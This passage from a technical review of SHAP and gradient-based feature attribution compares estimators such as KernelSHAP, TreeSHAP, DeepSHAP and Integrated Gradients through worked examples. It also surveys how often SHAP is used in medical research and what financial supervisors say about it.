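When no features or all four are known, the formula divides by zero, so the weight is infinite. The fitted line must then match the model exactly at those two points, so its intercept equals the baseline output and the attributions add up to the difference between the prediction and the baseline. For the sickness score, the intercept is 0 and the two symptoms' attributions add up to 2. The regression treats the symptoms alike, so each gets 1.

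LIME gives a group of features less weight the more features are missing from it. KernelSHAP gives equal weight to groups with one known feature and groups with one missing feature, and the least weight to groups with about half the features missing.

A regression over every group of features would still need all $2^M$ values. KernelSHAP saves time by sampling groups, filling in the features missing from each one with background data, and fitting the regression to that sample. Lundberg and Lee tested it on two decision trees, one that used all ten of its features and one that used only 3 of 100, and repeated each estimate 200 times. For the same number of model runs, KernelSHAP was more accurate than sampling contributions directly. LIME's values could be quite different from those of either method.

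The error in a KernelSHAP value depends on the model and the number of samples, so there is no standard margin of error. Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, compared several sampling methods on tree models whose exact values they could compute. KernelSHAP with paired groups approached the exact values fastest on datasets with 10 and 79 features. On a dataset with 280 features, adaptive methods, which estimate each feature separately and use more runs for features whose contributions vary a lot, were faster, probably because many of the 280 features hardly matter and need only a few runs. The adaptive methods also slowed down the least when the researchers added 100 useless features to the smallest dataset.

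### TreeSHAP and its two versions

A decision tree sends each input through a series of splits to a leaf, which holds the output. Whether an input reaches a particular leaf depends only on the features on the path to it, which are usually far fewer than the features in the dataset. Lundberg, Erion and Lee (2018), in *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles*, used this structure to avoid going through the groups of features one by one.

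The TreeSHAP algorithm moves down the tree and tracks what share of all feature groups would reach each branch. It does this separately for each group size because the Shapley weights depend on size. At each new split, a step called EXTEND updates the shares. A second step, UNWIND, removes a feature from the calculation when a tree splits on the same feature twice, and again at each leaf to work out how much each feature contributed. A model made of many trees adds up their outputs, so TreeSHAP handles each tree separately and adds up the attributions.

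With *M* features and *T* trees, each with at most *L* leaves and a maximum depth of *D*, TreeSHAP's running time grows with $TLD^2$ instead of $TL2^M$. For 1,000 trees of depth 10 and 100 features, these expressions equal roughly $10^8$ and $10^{36}$. Lundberg and colleagues explained a prediction from a model of this size in 0.08 seconds. TreeSHAP uses no random sampling, so rerunning it with the same settings gives the same values.

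The values TreeSHAP produces depend on how it treats absent features. The 2018 version, now called path-dependent TreeSHAP, follows both branches when a split uses an absent feature and weights each branch by the share of training examples that went down it. A later version, interventional TreeSHAP, fills in absent features from background rows and gives exact marginal SHAP values relative to those rows. Its running time grows with the number of background rows.

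Lundberg and colleagues meant the path-dependent version to compute conditional SHAP, but Chen, Covert and colleagues classify it as a biased estimate. A made-up tree shows why. It returns a risk of 80 for patients with both a fever and a cough, and 0 for everyone else. Of 100 training patients, 40 have both symptoms, 10 have only a fever, 10 have only a cough and 40 have neither. The average output is 32, so for a patient with both symptoms, SHAP divides the remaining 48 points between fever and cough.

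| Method | Output if only fever is known | Output if only cough is known | Fever | Cough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interventional TreeSHAP | 40 | 40 | 24 | 24 |
| Exact conditional SHAP | 64 | 64 | 24 | 24 |
| Path-dependent, tree splits on fever first | 64 | 40 | 36 | 12 |
| Path-dependent, tree splits on cough first | 40 | 64 | 12 | 36 |

Of the 50 patients with a cough, 40 also have a fever, so the conditional value for a known cough is 80% of 80, or 64. If the tree splits on fever first, the path-dependent method weights that split before using the information about the cough. Because half of all patients have a fever, it gives the fever branch only half the weight and gets 40.

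The two trees return the same output for every patient, but reversing the order of the splits swaps the path-dependent attributions. Averaging over a large ensemble may reduce some of this effect, but the method doesn't guarantee it. If a study reports only that it used "TreeSHAP", readers can't tell whether its rankings partly reflect the order of the splits.

*TreeGrad-Ranker* (2026) describes later, faster versions of the algorithm, whose running time per tree grows with *LD* rather than *LD*². One of these, an early form of Linear TreeShap, is less numerically stable than its successor, so a mathematically exact method can still suffer from rounding errors.

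### DeepSHAP

DeepSHAP estimates SHAP values for neural networks by working backwards through the simple steps that make up the network. It builds on DeepLIFT, which runs the network on both the input and a reference input and compares each unit's values between the two runs. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (2017) describes DeepLIFT's Rescale rule, which gives a unit the multiplier Δ*y*/Δ*x* if its input changes by Δ*x* between the runs and its output by Δ*y*. DeepLIFT combines the multipliers along each path from the output back to a feature, adds the results across paths, and multiplies the sum by the feature's difference from its reference value.

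*Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) shows that DeepLIFT applies the same chain rule as gradients, except that each nonlinear unit uses its average slope between the two runs instead of its slope at the input.

DeepSHAP defines the multipliers using the SHAP values of the network's small components, and averages the results over background data. The computation it needs grows with the size of the network and the number of background rows, but not with the number of feature groups. But it has an error that more computation can't remove. It combines the components' Shapley values as if the network were linear, so the result doesn't generally equal the Shapley values of the whole network.

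For example, a network with one unit might return savings minus debt, or zero if that is negative. The applicant has savings of 3 and debt of 1, and the baseline has 0 for both. The output is 2. With only savings known, it is 3, and with only debt known, it is 0, since the unit can't go below zero. Savings therefore add 3 if they come first and 2 if they come second, for a Shapley value of 2.5. Debt adds 0 if it comes first and −1 if it comes second, for a Shapley value of −0.5.

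DeepSHAP with the Rescale rule gives 3 and −1. Between baseline and input, the sum inside the unit and the unit's output both rise from 0 to 2, so the multiplier is 1. The rule uses only the two complete inputs, so it misses the case of debt without savings, where the zero limit would apply.

Sarpong and Commey describe DeepSHAP as exact for networks made of linear layers and units of this kind, with one fixed baseline. The example shows that this isn't true in general, and Chen, Covert and colleagues are right to call the method biased, though they still consider it useful because it is fast. They also review an alternative, Deep Approximate Shapley Propagation, which had lower bias than DeepLIFT in tests but may need a number of model runs that grows with the square of the number of features.

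### GradientSHAP

GradientSHAP uses the network's ordinary derivatives. It draws a baseline *x*′ at random from the background data, picks a random point on the straight line between *x*′ and the input *x*, and takes the derivative of the output there. It multiplies the derivative for each feature by that feature's difference from the baseline, then averages over many draws:

$$\phi_i = \mathbb{E}_{x',\,\alpha}\left[(x_i - x'_i)\,\frac{\partial f\bigl(x' + \alpha(x-x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\right]$$

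Here α is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. Some implementations also add random noise to the input (Cedro and Chlebus, 2026, *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality*). Each draw requires only one backward pass through the network, so the method is practical for images with many thousands of pixels, where KernelSHAP usually has to work with patches.

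With few draws, the estimates vary between runs. More draws reduce that variation, but the estimate then approaches an average of Integrated Gradients over the baselines, which is not in general equal to the Shapley value. *Additive-feature-attribution methods* (Cremades, Hoyas and Vinuesa, 2024), a review of applications in fluid dynamics, nevertheless presents these averages as SHAP values, alongside those from KernelSHAP and TreeSHAP.

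In the savings example, every point between the baseline and the applicant has more savings than debt, so the derivatives are always 1 and −1, and GradientSHAP without added noise gives 3 and −1. So KernelSHAP, run on all the groups, gives the Shapley values of 2.5 and −0.5, while two other methods with SHAP in their names agree with Integrated Gradients.

### Exact values for larger networks

SHAP estimators for neural networks are hard to check because the exact values are usually unavailable. *Verified SHAP* lets researchers compute them in more cases. The method sorts groups of features into batches according to which features are present or absent, then calculates upper and lower limits on the network's output across each batch. If the limits are equal, the method doesn't need to evaluate the groups individually; otherwise, it splits the batch on another feature. At any stage, the limits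 give a range that must contain the SHAP value.

For one image of a handwritten digit divided into 64 patches, Boetius and colleagues obtained exact values in 34 seconds, even though there were more than $10^{19}$ groups of patches. The network's output was constant across many of these groups. On tabular data with marginal SHAP, they obtained exact values for up to 25 features, in a median of 316 seconds. For a dataset with 60 features, they narrowed each value to within 10% of the network's output in 13 seconds. The method failed on three other datasets with fewer than 60 features. The networks were also small by current standards, and one had a single hidden layer of eight units.

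These results also gave a new way to test the estimators. On a 22-feature mushroom dataset, computing exact values took 25 seconds. A single KernelSHAP run was faster but gave no indication of its error. Repeating it 100 times to measure the variation took 346 seconds, and even with the largest sample that fitted in memory, KernelSHAP was less accurate than the exact method. LeverageSHAP, a newer estimator that chooses its groups more carefully, had smaller errors than KernelSHAP. TreeMSR, which approximates the value function with a tree model, was better on some datasets and worse on others.

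Other recent work exploits the structure of particular models. *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* (2026) lists exact algorithms for Gaussian processes, graph neural networks and several other model types.

No algorithm is likely to compute exact SHAP values quickly for every model. The problem is #P-hard for general neural networks, which means that a method guaranteed to finish in polynomial time would also solve a large class of counting problems that no one knows how to solve that quickly. This result concerns the worst case, so it doesn't contradict the 34 seconds for the digit.

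The difficulty of computing SHAP also depends on the feature distribution and the kind of output. *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* (2025) notes that SHAP can be NP-hard even for a decision tree if the features follow a naive Bayes distribution, a simple statistical model in which they are independent within each class. TreeSHAP is fast on the same tree because it instead uses background rows or the counts stored in the tree. *Additive Models Explained* (2025) finds that for models that add up separate feature effects, the difficulty can differ between regression and classification. Unlike its effect on the sum, a feature's effect on a yes-or-no decision based on that sum depends on the other features.

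### One name for several algorithms

The term "SHAP" can refer to different algorithms and different value functions. *Fourier Analysis on the Boolean Hypercube via Hoeffding Functional Decomposition* (2025) notes that KernelSHAP and TreeSHAP in the standard software differ in both what they aim to compute and how they compute it.

Comparisons between SHAP and gradient-based methods are also blurred because some SHAP estimators use gradients themselves. KernelSHAP is perturbation-based, whereas GradientSHAP uses derivatives and DeepSHAP modifies the rule for calculating them. If a study finds that "SHAP" and Integrated Gradients rank features alike, the result means much less if the study used GradientSHAP, which averages the same kind of derivatives as Integrated Gradients, than if it used KernelSHAP.

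If two attribution methods explain a model's output on different scales, the mismatch can make their results look different when the methods agree, or hide a real difference. Boosted tree classifiers usually add up their trees on the log-odds scale, so TreeSHAP's shortcut of adding attributions across trees gives log-odds attributions. KernelSHAP works with whatever output the analyst supplies, which is often a probability. Lundberg and Lee's comparison on handwritten digits had such a mismatch, because they applied DeepLIFT to a layer before the network's final probabilities but applied KernelSHAP and LIME to the final output. Some of the difference they found may therefore have come from the scale.

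A reader can't interpret a SHAP result without knowing the estimator (including the version of TreeSHAP), the background data and the output scale. Chen, Covert and colleagues also ask researchers who use a sampling method to show that the estimates have converged. They warn that the usual rule, which ends sampling once the estimated error falls below a threshold, may do so while the feature ranking can still change. This matters for any comparison based on rank correlation. If two KernelSHAP runs on the same prediction have a ρ of only 0.9, a ρ of 0.85 between KernelSHAP and another method is weak evidence that the methods themselves disagree.

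## Why SHAP is widely used, and how often it is used alone

SHAP is the most common explanation method in several fields where reviewers have counted the methods used, though its share varies a lot between fields.

Most of the counts come from medicine. *Machine Learning for the Analysis of Healthy Lifestyle Data* (Estrella, Capdevila and colleagues, 2026) reviews studies that relate exercise, diet, sleep and stress to health. *What Is Missing in Surgical Risk Stratification and Outcome Prediction* (Dong, Ke and colleagues, 2026) covers models that predict deaths and complications after surgery. *Explainable Machine Learning Predictive Models for Surgical Site Infections* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) and *Machine Learning in Palliative Care* (Zaidi, Dolatabadi and colleagues, 2026) review the topics in their titles. *Rule of Thumb* (Rawal, Onitiu and colleagues, 2026) reports a search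 across the sciences for papers that explain a model in order to propose a new scientific hypothesis.

| Review | Total reviewed | With an explanation method | With SHAP | Most common alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifestyle: Estrella and colleagues | 65 studies | 22 | 21 | LIME, 1 |
| Surgical risk: Dong and colleagues | 190 studies | 56 | 26 | Impurity-based importance, 16 |
| Wound infection: Sun and colleagues | 98 models | 47 (complex models only) | 27 | Permutation importance, 7 |
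| Scientific discovery: Rawal and colleagues | 1,151 papers | 56 | 39 | Not given |
| Palliative care: Zaidi and colleagues | 121 studies | 61 | 9 | Feature-importance rankings, 45 |

Impurity-based importance applies only to tree models and adds up how much each feature's splits help separate the training examples. Permutation importance shuffles one feature's values and measures how much worse the model performs.

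SHAP leads only among studies that explain their models, and many don't. Of all 190 surgical studies, 14% used it.

The figure for scientific discovery is probably too high. The search terms included "SHAP" but no other method's name, so the search could find a paper that mentioned only SHAP but not one that mentioned only LIME. A language model then cut the 1,151 papers to 111, which the researchers checked by hand. Their goal was to show that many scientists rely on methods of this kind, which compete with their own Rule of Thumb, rather than to measure SHAP's exact share.

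Palliative care is the clear exception. Part of the gap may come from the categories, since "feature-importance ranking" is a type of output that several algorithms can produce, while SHAP is a single method. But 9 of 61 studies is still a small share, and the age of the papers doesn't explain it, since 84 of the 121 studies appeared in 2021 or later and the search ran until February 2026.

### How often SHAP is the only method

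*A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (Donoso-Guzmán, Sirka Kacafírková and colleagues, 2025) covers 82 studies in which people, mostly with medical training, evaluated explanations from a working AI system. The system used one explanation method in 55 of the studies and combined several in another 23. Only 4 studies compared methods with each other. SHAP was the most used method, appearing in 17 studies.

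That total of 17 doesn't match the review's own table of methods, which lists 23 papers under SHAP. Matching those 23 against the list of single-method studies shows that 10 used SHAP alone, 10 combined it with something else and 3 compared it with other methods. The combinations often added a different kind of explanation, such as a summary of the dataset or a counterfactual (a statement of what would have to change for the prediction to change). Only 5 of the 23 papers also appear under another type of attribution method, so the other 18 had no second set of attributions to compare with SHAP's.

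Lifestyle research looks similar. Of the 22 studies that used a specific explanation method, 21 used SHAP and one used LIME, so apparently none used both.

*Enhancing SHAP Explainability for Diagnostic and Prognostic ML Models in Alzheimer Disease* (2026) reports that most SHAP studies of the disease also explain just one model, mainly by looking over the results. Relying on one model is a problem if the aim is to learn about the world rather than about that model. The Markup, a news organisation, audited Amazon's product rankings by training a random forest on listings from the site and applying SHAP to it. Rawal and colleagues repeated the audit with a second, equally accurate random forest. SHAP still ranked Amazon's ownership of the brand first, but the importance of the other features changed, so in this case a second model was a useful check even without a second explanation method.

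### Images and language models

SHAP leads mostly on tabular data. Of the 23 SHAP papers that Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues list, 20 used tables of patient data and only one used images. Grad-CAM, which came second overall with 7 studies, is the leading method for images. It uses gradients to highlight the regions that most affect the output of a convolutional network, a common type of image model. Ten of the 27 image studies used methods from Grad-CAM's wider family, which pass information backwards through the network. Alzheimer's research follows the same pattern, using SHAP and LIME mainly for tables, and Grad-CAM and a related method called layer-wise relevance propagation for brain scans.

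None of these reviews ranks methods for language models, so they don't show that any one method leads there. The amount of computation SHAP requires is an obvious obstacle. By default, it needs 500 extra model runs to explain one output of a language model, and LIME needs 5,000. If the model is only available through a company's paid service, each run costs money. Rawal and colleagues also timed SHAP on a fairly small language model that predicts the outcome of appeals in Indian courts. Without a graphics processor, one explanation took 22 minutes on average. Gradient-based methods are faster, but they require access to the model's weights, which most commercial providers don't give.

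*Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025) describes two other approaches to explaining language models, neither of which divides the output among the inputs. Attribution graphs, which researchers have applied to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, trace some of the intermediate steps between a prompt and the response. A user can also read the reasoning that some models write out before they answer, but this text may not reflect how the model reached its conclusion.

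### Testing the reasons for SHAP's popularity

The reviews count the methods that papers use but don't record why researchers chose them. Papers that use or describe SHAP tend to praise the same few things about it, and the counts allow a rough test of some of them.

One reason SHAP is widely used is its mathematical basis. *Trustworthy AI in Digital Health* (2026), a review of explanation methods, states that SHAP "guarantees a fair distribution" of the prediction among the features. "Fair" here means that the distribution has the properties in the uniqueness theorem. Even with the limits described earlier, the theorem is a reason to prefer SHAP to LIME, whose weights have no such justification. But many researchers use methods without this justification. In the surgical studies, impurity-based importance and regression coefficients were together used 26 times, as often as SHAP.

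SHAP is also practical because one software package covers almost any model. This helps researchers who train several models and keep the best, as 40 of the 65 lifestyle studies did. They couldn't use regression coefficients to explain a neural network, or Grad-CAM to explain a random forest. But LIME and permutation importance also work with any model, so this doesn't explain why 21 studies used SHAP and only one used LIME.

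The single interface also hides differences between the algorithms behind it. *Uncertainty Gating for Cost-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which compares five methods, uses "SHAP" to mean TreeSHAP for tree models and KernelSHAP with 100 background samples for everything else. If SHAP looks more stable on the tree models, the cause could be the models themselves or KernelSHAP's sampling, which TreeSHAP doesn't use.

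TreeSHAP has the advantage of speed. *TRACE* (2026), which proposes a way to monitor explanations of AI systems in use, also mentions this advantage. Tree models are also common in medicine. Random forests appeared in 115 of the 190 surgical studies, and XGBoost, a form of boosted trees, appeared in 64. Of the 27 wound-infection models explained with SHAP, 18 were ensembles, a group that includes random forests and XGBoost.

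But researchers who use tree models don't always use SHAP. In palliative care, 45 studies used random forests and 36 used boosted trees, yet only 9 used SHAP. Impurity-based importance is also fast to compute, since the software can calculate it from splits the trees have already made. So speed makes SHAP practical for tree models, but it doesn't explain why researchers prefer SHAP to a method that is at least as fast.

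Dong and colleagues note that impurity-based importance shows that a feature matters but not whether it raises or lowers the predicted risk. SHAP values show both, for one patient or for a whole dataset, and the Alzheimer paper says this combination is why SHAP is popular in that field. Because the values add up, they are also easy to plot. A force plot shows features pushing one prediction up or down from the baseline. A beeswarm plot has a row for each feature and a dot for each patient, placed by SHAP value and usually coloured by the feature's value, so a reader can quickly see that high blood sugar goes with higher predicted risk.

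A force plot would look just as convincing with different numbers in it. Rawal and colleagues drew two for the same prediction, a 23.5% chance of diabetes for a 30-year-old, one using SHAP and the other using Rule of Thumb, which measures how much knowing a feature's value should change a guess about the model's output. In both plots, blood sugar lowered the risk the most, but age raised the risk according to SHAP and lowered it according to Rule of Thumb. The two methods measure different things, so neither has to be wrong, but a reader who saw only one plot couldn't tell from it that the other method gave a different result.

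The remaining explanation is precedent. Rawal and colleagues count more than 100,000 citations for SHAP and LIME together, and a researcher who uses a familiar method has less to justify. Data scientists also tend to favour KernelSHAP when methods conflict. In lifestyle research, 21 of 22 studies used SHAP, compared with 9 of 61 in palliative care. The algorithm is the same in both fields, so habit would explain the difference better than any feature of the algorithm. This is a guess, because the two fields may also differ in their models, and the reviewers certainly used different categories.

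### Agreement with human judgement

Lundberg and Lee also argued for SHAP because it divides credit the way people do. Their evidence was the two small studies described earlier, on the sickness score (30 people) and the three men's earnings (52 people), where the most common answers were closest to SHAP's. They assumed that a good explanation should agree with those given by people who understand the model.

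Participants could understand these models because each was a short story with a simple rule. The studies could therefore show how people divide credit when they know the whole rule, though Lundberg and Lee don't say how many participants gave the most common answers. No participant tried to understand a model with hundreds of trees, predict what it would do next or notice when it was wrong, so the studies couldn't show whether SHAP values help with any of these tasks.

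Rawal and colleagues ran a more realistic comparison on 101 of the Indian court appeals. Law students had marked the passages they thought decided each case, and the researchers measured how well each method's attributions picked out those passages. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is about what guessing would achieve. Rule of Thumb scored 0.77, SHAP 0.74, Integrated Gradients 0.65 and LIME 0.62.

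SHAP again came closer to human judgement than the older alternatives, this time on a real language model. But the researchers note that the score measures only agreement with law students. A model might reach the right verdict because of a phrase no lawyer would consider relevant. An accurate explanation of that model would highlight the phrase and get a low score.

### What financial supervisors say about SHAP

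In a September 2025 paper, Pérez-Cruz and colleagues present SHAP, LIME and counterfactuals as useful ways to explain models that are too complex to read directly. They wrote it for the Financial Stability Institute, a part of the Bank for International Settlements that works with financial supervisors around the world, but the views are their own, not the bank's. They warn that explanations may misrepresent the model, change drastically after a small change in the input, fail to hold for a wider population, or look plausible when they are misleading. There is also no accepted way to measure whether an explanation is correct. They cite research that found perturbation-based methods more vulnerable to instability than gradient-based ones.

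Rawal and colleagues tried the attack described earlier, which hides a model's discrimination, on both SHAP and LIME. In nine of ten experiments, the explanations ranked the sensitive feature (race or gender) first no more than 5% of the time. These models were designed to deceive, so the result is weak evidence about ordinary models, but it matters a good deal to a supervisor examining a firm with something to hide.

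Pérez-Cruz and colleagues write that a single explanation method "may not be fully informative" for complex models, and that supervisors may need to require several. Their reason is that different people need different explanations. A bank's model developers may want to know which factors matter across all applicants, while a customer may be better served by a counterfactual, such as that their mortgage would have been approved if their average debt had been 15% lower. A bank could follow this advice by adding counterfactuals to SHAP and still never test whether the SHAP values are right, for example by comparing them with the results of another attribution method.

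They also cite a UK survey as finding that financial firms used feature importance and SHAP more than other methods, but they give no percentages. The Bank of England ran that survey with the Financial Conduct Authority, and its report, *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), says that 75% of firms already used AI. A law firm's summary, Stephenson Harwood's *The Bank of England and the FCA's survey on AI* (2024), says the survey had 118 respondents.

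In guidance from July 2025, summarised by Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, the International Association of Insurance Supervisors suggests that insurers could be allowed to use complex AI if they also use tools such as Shapley values or LIME and recognise their limits. If the risks are high or the tools aren't good enough, insurers could consider a simpler model instead.

The association also gives an example of how an insurer might use SHAP to tell a customer that 40% of the impact on their premium came from driving history, 30% from the type of vehicle and 20% from location. Such percentages are easy to read but hard to define when some attributions are negative. In the earlier example of savings and debt, the SHAP values were 2.5 and −0.5, which are 125% and −25% of their total of 2. Ignoring the minus sign gives 83% and 17%, but the customer can no longer see that the two factors worked in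 opposite directions.

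## How gradient-based methods differ from SHAP

If a study has explained a neural network with SHAP alone, a gradient-based method is an obvious second one to try. Some gradient-based methods measure nearly the same thing as SHAP, but others measure something quite different. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) groups the plain gradient and SmoothGrad with LIME, because all three approximate the model close to the input. It groups Integrated Gradients with SHAP, because both depend on how the model behaves at a baseline that may be far from the input. Whether methods are perturbation-based or gradient-based is therefore a poor guide to which ones should agree.

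### The gradient and SmoothGrad

The gradient attribution of feature *i* is the partial derivative of the model *f* at the input *x*:

$$g_i(x) = \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

It needs no baseline, because it describes only the effect of a tiny change at the input.

A feature can matter a great deal and still have a gradient of zero. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example of a model with one feature, whose output rises from 0 to 1 as *x* goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At *x* = 2 the gradient is 0, but the output is 1 higher than at a baseline of *x* = 0, so any method that satisfies completeness must give the feature an attribution of 1.

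In the earlier one-feature example, where the score peaks at *x* = 1, SHAP gave a person at the peak an attribution of +2, while the gradient there is 0. Both numbers are correct, but the gradient is much more useful to someone wondering whether to raise *x* further.

For images, many researchers plot the absolute value of the gradient, which hides whether brightening a pixel would raise or lower the score. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) found in *SmoothGrad* that taking the absolute value gave clearer pictures for photographs. In a network that recognises balls, the derivatives might be negative for a dark ball on a bright background and positive for a white ball on a dark background, although the ball matters in both. A comparison with SHAP therefore has to specify whether it ranks signed or absolute values.

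Gradient maps also tend to look noisy, with bright pixels scattered over the picture. Smilkov and colleagues moved gradually between two images that a person couldn't tell apart, and the derivatives for a single pixel fluctuated sharply along the way. SmoothGrad reduces this noise by averaging the gradient over *n* noisy copies of the input:

$$\mathrm{SG}_i(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} g_i(x + \varepsilon_k), \qquad \varepsilon_k \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2)$$

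The noise *ε* follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. Smilkov and colleagues recommend a σ of 10–20% of the range of pixel values, and saw little change beyond 50 copies. They chose these settings by looking at the maps, since they had no correct attributions to compare the maps with. *AdaptGrad* (2024) reports that some copies fall outside the range of valid inputs and add more noise.

SmoothGrad measures the average sensitivity of the output around the input, so it is still much closer to the gradient than to SHAP. In the example with the flat section, its value stays near 0 unless the noise often pushes *x* below 1.

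### Gradient × Input and Integrated Gradients

Gradient × Input multiplies each derivative by the feature's value. This amounts to using a baseline of zero, and the general version puts the baseline *x*′ into the formula:

$$(x_i - x'_i)\,\frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

The result is the contribution each feature would make if the slope at the input were the same all the way from the baseline.

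Gradient × Input, Integrated Gradients and SHAP with a single baseline all give zero attribution to a feature that equals its baseline value. If black pixels have the value 0, for example, a black ball on a white background can never show up in a Gradient × Input map, as Smilkov and colleagues point out.

When the slope changes between baseline and input, attributions based only on the slope at the input may not add up to the change in the output. *Axiomatic Attribution for Multilinear Functions* (Sun and Sundararajan, 2011) gives the example of a firm that buys goods abroad. Its spending is the quantity times the price times the exchange rate. From one quarter to the next, the quantity rises from 4 to 5, the price from 1 to 12 and the exchange rate from 1 to 1.5, so spending rises by 86, from 4 to 90. Multiplying each change by the slope at the second quarter's values attributes 18 to quantity,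 82.5 to price and 30 to the exchange rate, which add up to 130.5. SHAP and Integrated Gradients both give about 8.6, 62.3 and 15.1, which add up to 86.

Integrated Gradients, which Sundararajan and colleagues introduced, replaces the slope at the input with the average slope along the straight line from the baseline:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\bigl(x' + \alpha(x - x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

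The model receives the baseline at α = 0 and the input at α = 1. The attributions measure how much each feature contributes to the change in output as all the features move together from their baseline values to their input values.

In practice, software averages the derivatives at points along the line. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually bring the sum within 5% of the correct total, although a translation network needed 100 to 1,000. They recommend comparing the sum of the attributions with the gap between the prediction and the baseline output, and adding points if the two don't match. This check is less useful for SHAP values from sampled orders, because those always add up.

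*Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* calls the gradient "local" and calls methods "global" if they explain the difference between the model's output and its output at a baseline. In the usual sense of the words, all of these methods are local, because they explain a single prediction.

### Three worked cases

The table gives the attributions for two features in three small models. The first model is linear, with weights of 1 and 10, and the input is 20 units from the baseline on the first feature and 1 unit on the second. The other two models have a baseline of (0, 0).

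| Model | SHAP | Integrated Gradients | Gradient | Gradient × (input − baseline) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, weights 1 and 10 | 20, 10 | 20, 10 | 1, 10 | 20, 10 |
| 5*x* + 5*y* − 8*xy* at (1, 1) | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | −3, −3 | −3, −3 |
| *x*²*y* at (1, 1) | 1/2, 1/2 | 2/3, 1/3 | 2, 1 | 2, 1 |

In the linear model, SHAP ranks the first feature higher and the gradient ranks the second one higher, so their rank correlation is −1. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* gives a similar example. An investor's capital in ten years will be 1.05 times the first investment plus 10 times the second. With $100,000 in the first and $1,000 in the second, the contributions are $105,000 and $10,000 (the paper misprints the latter as $1,000). The contributions show where the capital comes from, but an investor deciding where to put one more dollar should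 use the slopes, which favor the second investment.

The reversal also depends on the units. If someone measures the first feature in units 20 times as large, its weight becomes 20 and its distance from the baseline becomes 1. The gradient is then (20, 10), which puts the features in the same order as SHAP. The SHAP values don't change.

Gradient × Input without an explicit baseline also depends on where a scale places zero. Suppose a patient's risk rises by 1 for every degree Celsius. A temperature of 38 °C gets an attribution of 38. In Fahrenheit, the same temperature is 100.4 and the slope is 1/1.8, so the attribution is about 55.8. Multiplying the slope by the difference from a normal 37 °C gives 1 on either scale.

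The second model is the sickness score from earlier (5 for either symptom alone, 2 for both), written as a formula. Its derivative with respect to *x* is 5 − 8*y*, which is −3 when the other symptom is present. Along the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), the derivative falls steadily from 5 to −3, and Integrated Gradients averages all the values along the way to get 1. SHAP averages only the two end values, 5 and −3, and also gets 1.

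Here the gradient has the opposite sign from the SHAP and Integrated Gradients attributions. The gradient matches the score's rise of 3 when a patient recovers from one symptom, while SHAP and Integrated Gradients explain why the score is 2 rather than 0.

In the third model, SHAP and Integrated Gradients give different attributions. SHAP gives each feature 1/2, because each adds nothing if it comes first and 1 if it comes second. Integrated Gradients averages the derivatives along the straight line, which are 2α² for *x* and α² for *y*, and so gives them 2/3 and 1/3. The slopes at the input are 2 and 1, which add up to 3, although the output is 1.

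With a single baseline, SHAP runs this model only at the four corners, (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). The functions *x*²*y* and *xy* have the same values there, so SHAP gives them the same attributions. Integrated Gradients also uses the points in between, and for *x*²*y* it attributes more to *x* than to *y* because *x* is squared.

This is an advantage if the in-between values mean something, but here each symptom is either present or absent. The formula 5*x* + 5*y* − 8*x*²*y* gives the same sickness score as the original for every possible patient, so SHAP still attributes 1 to each symptom. Integrated Gradients attributes −1/3 to *x* and 7/3 to *y*. A network trained only on zeros and ones could compute either formula, since the data don't determine its output for values in between.

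### The link through the Aumann–Shapley value

With a single baseline, SHAP and Integrated Gradients both move from the baseline to the input and record how much the output changes as each feature moves. With two features, the possible inputs form a rectangle with the baseline and the input at opposite corners. SHAP follows the edges, moving one feature all the way before starting the next, and averages over all orders. Integrated Gradients follows the diagonal, moving both features together. The attributions from any such path add up to the total change in output between the baseline and the input.

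The diagonal path in Integrated Gradients comes from the Aumann–Shapley value. In 1974 Robert Aumann and Lloyd Shapley extended Shapley values to games with infinitely many players, each too small to matter alone. Economists use their method to divide the cost of a shared project. They imagine everyone's demand growing in proportion from zero to its final level, and charge each participant for the cost that their own demand adds along the way. Integrated Gradients applies the same formula to a model, with the baseline in place of zero demand.

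Sundararajan and Najmi explain how ordinary Shapley values turn into this method. Split each feature into *m* equal steps, treat every step as a separate player, and calculate Shapley values for all the players. In the model *x*²*y*, the steps of *x* together receive

$$\frac{2}{3} - \frac{1}{6m}$$

With one step, the attribution is 1/2, the same as SHAP's. It rises to 0.583 with two steps, 0.65 with ten, and 0.665 with a hundred, which is very close to the 2/3 from Integrated Gradients. When many small steps are taken in random order, the two features usually change by similar amounts along the way, so most paths stay near the diagonal.

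Shapley values can also approach the Aumann–Shapley result when an input has many natural parts. *OperatorSHAP* (Stiller, Czaja and colleagues, 2026) treats points in space as players to explain networks that simulate physical systems. For the Burgers equation, a simple model of fluid flow, it compares estimated Shapley values on grids of 32 and 128 points. Once scaled for the number of points, the values on the finer grid were closer to the Aumann–Shapley result.

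It is also possible to write SHAP as Integrated Gradients for a different function. Suppose each feature *j* is present with probability *t*ⱼ, independently of the others, and let *F* be the average of the value function *v*(*S*) over the resulting groups. The game theorist Guillermo Owen called *F* the multilinear extension of the game. His theorem, as *Leverage-Enhanced Sampling Owen Method for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026) presents it, is

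$$\phi_i = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial t_i}(t, t, \dots, t)\,dt$$

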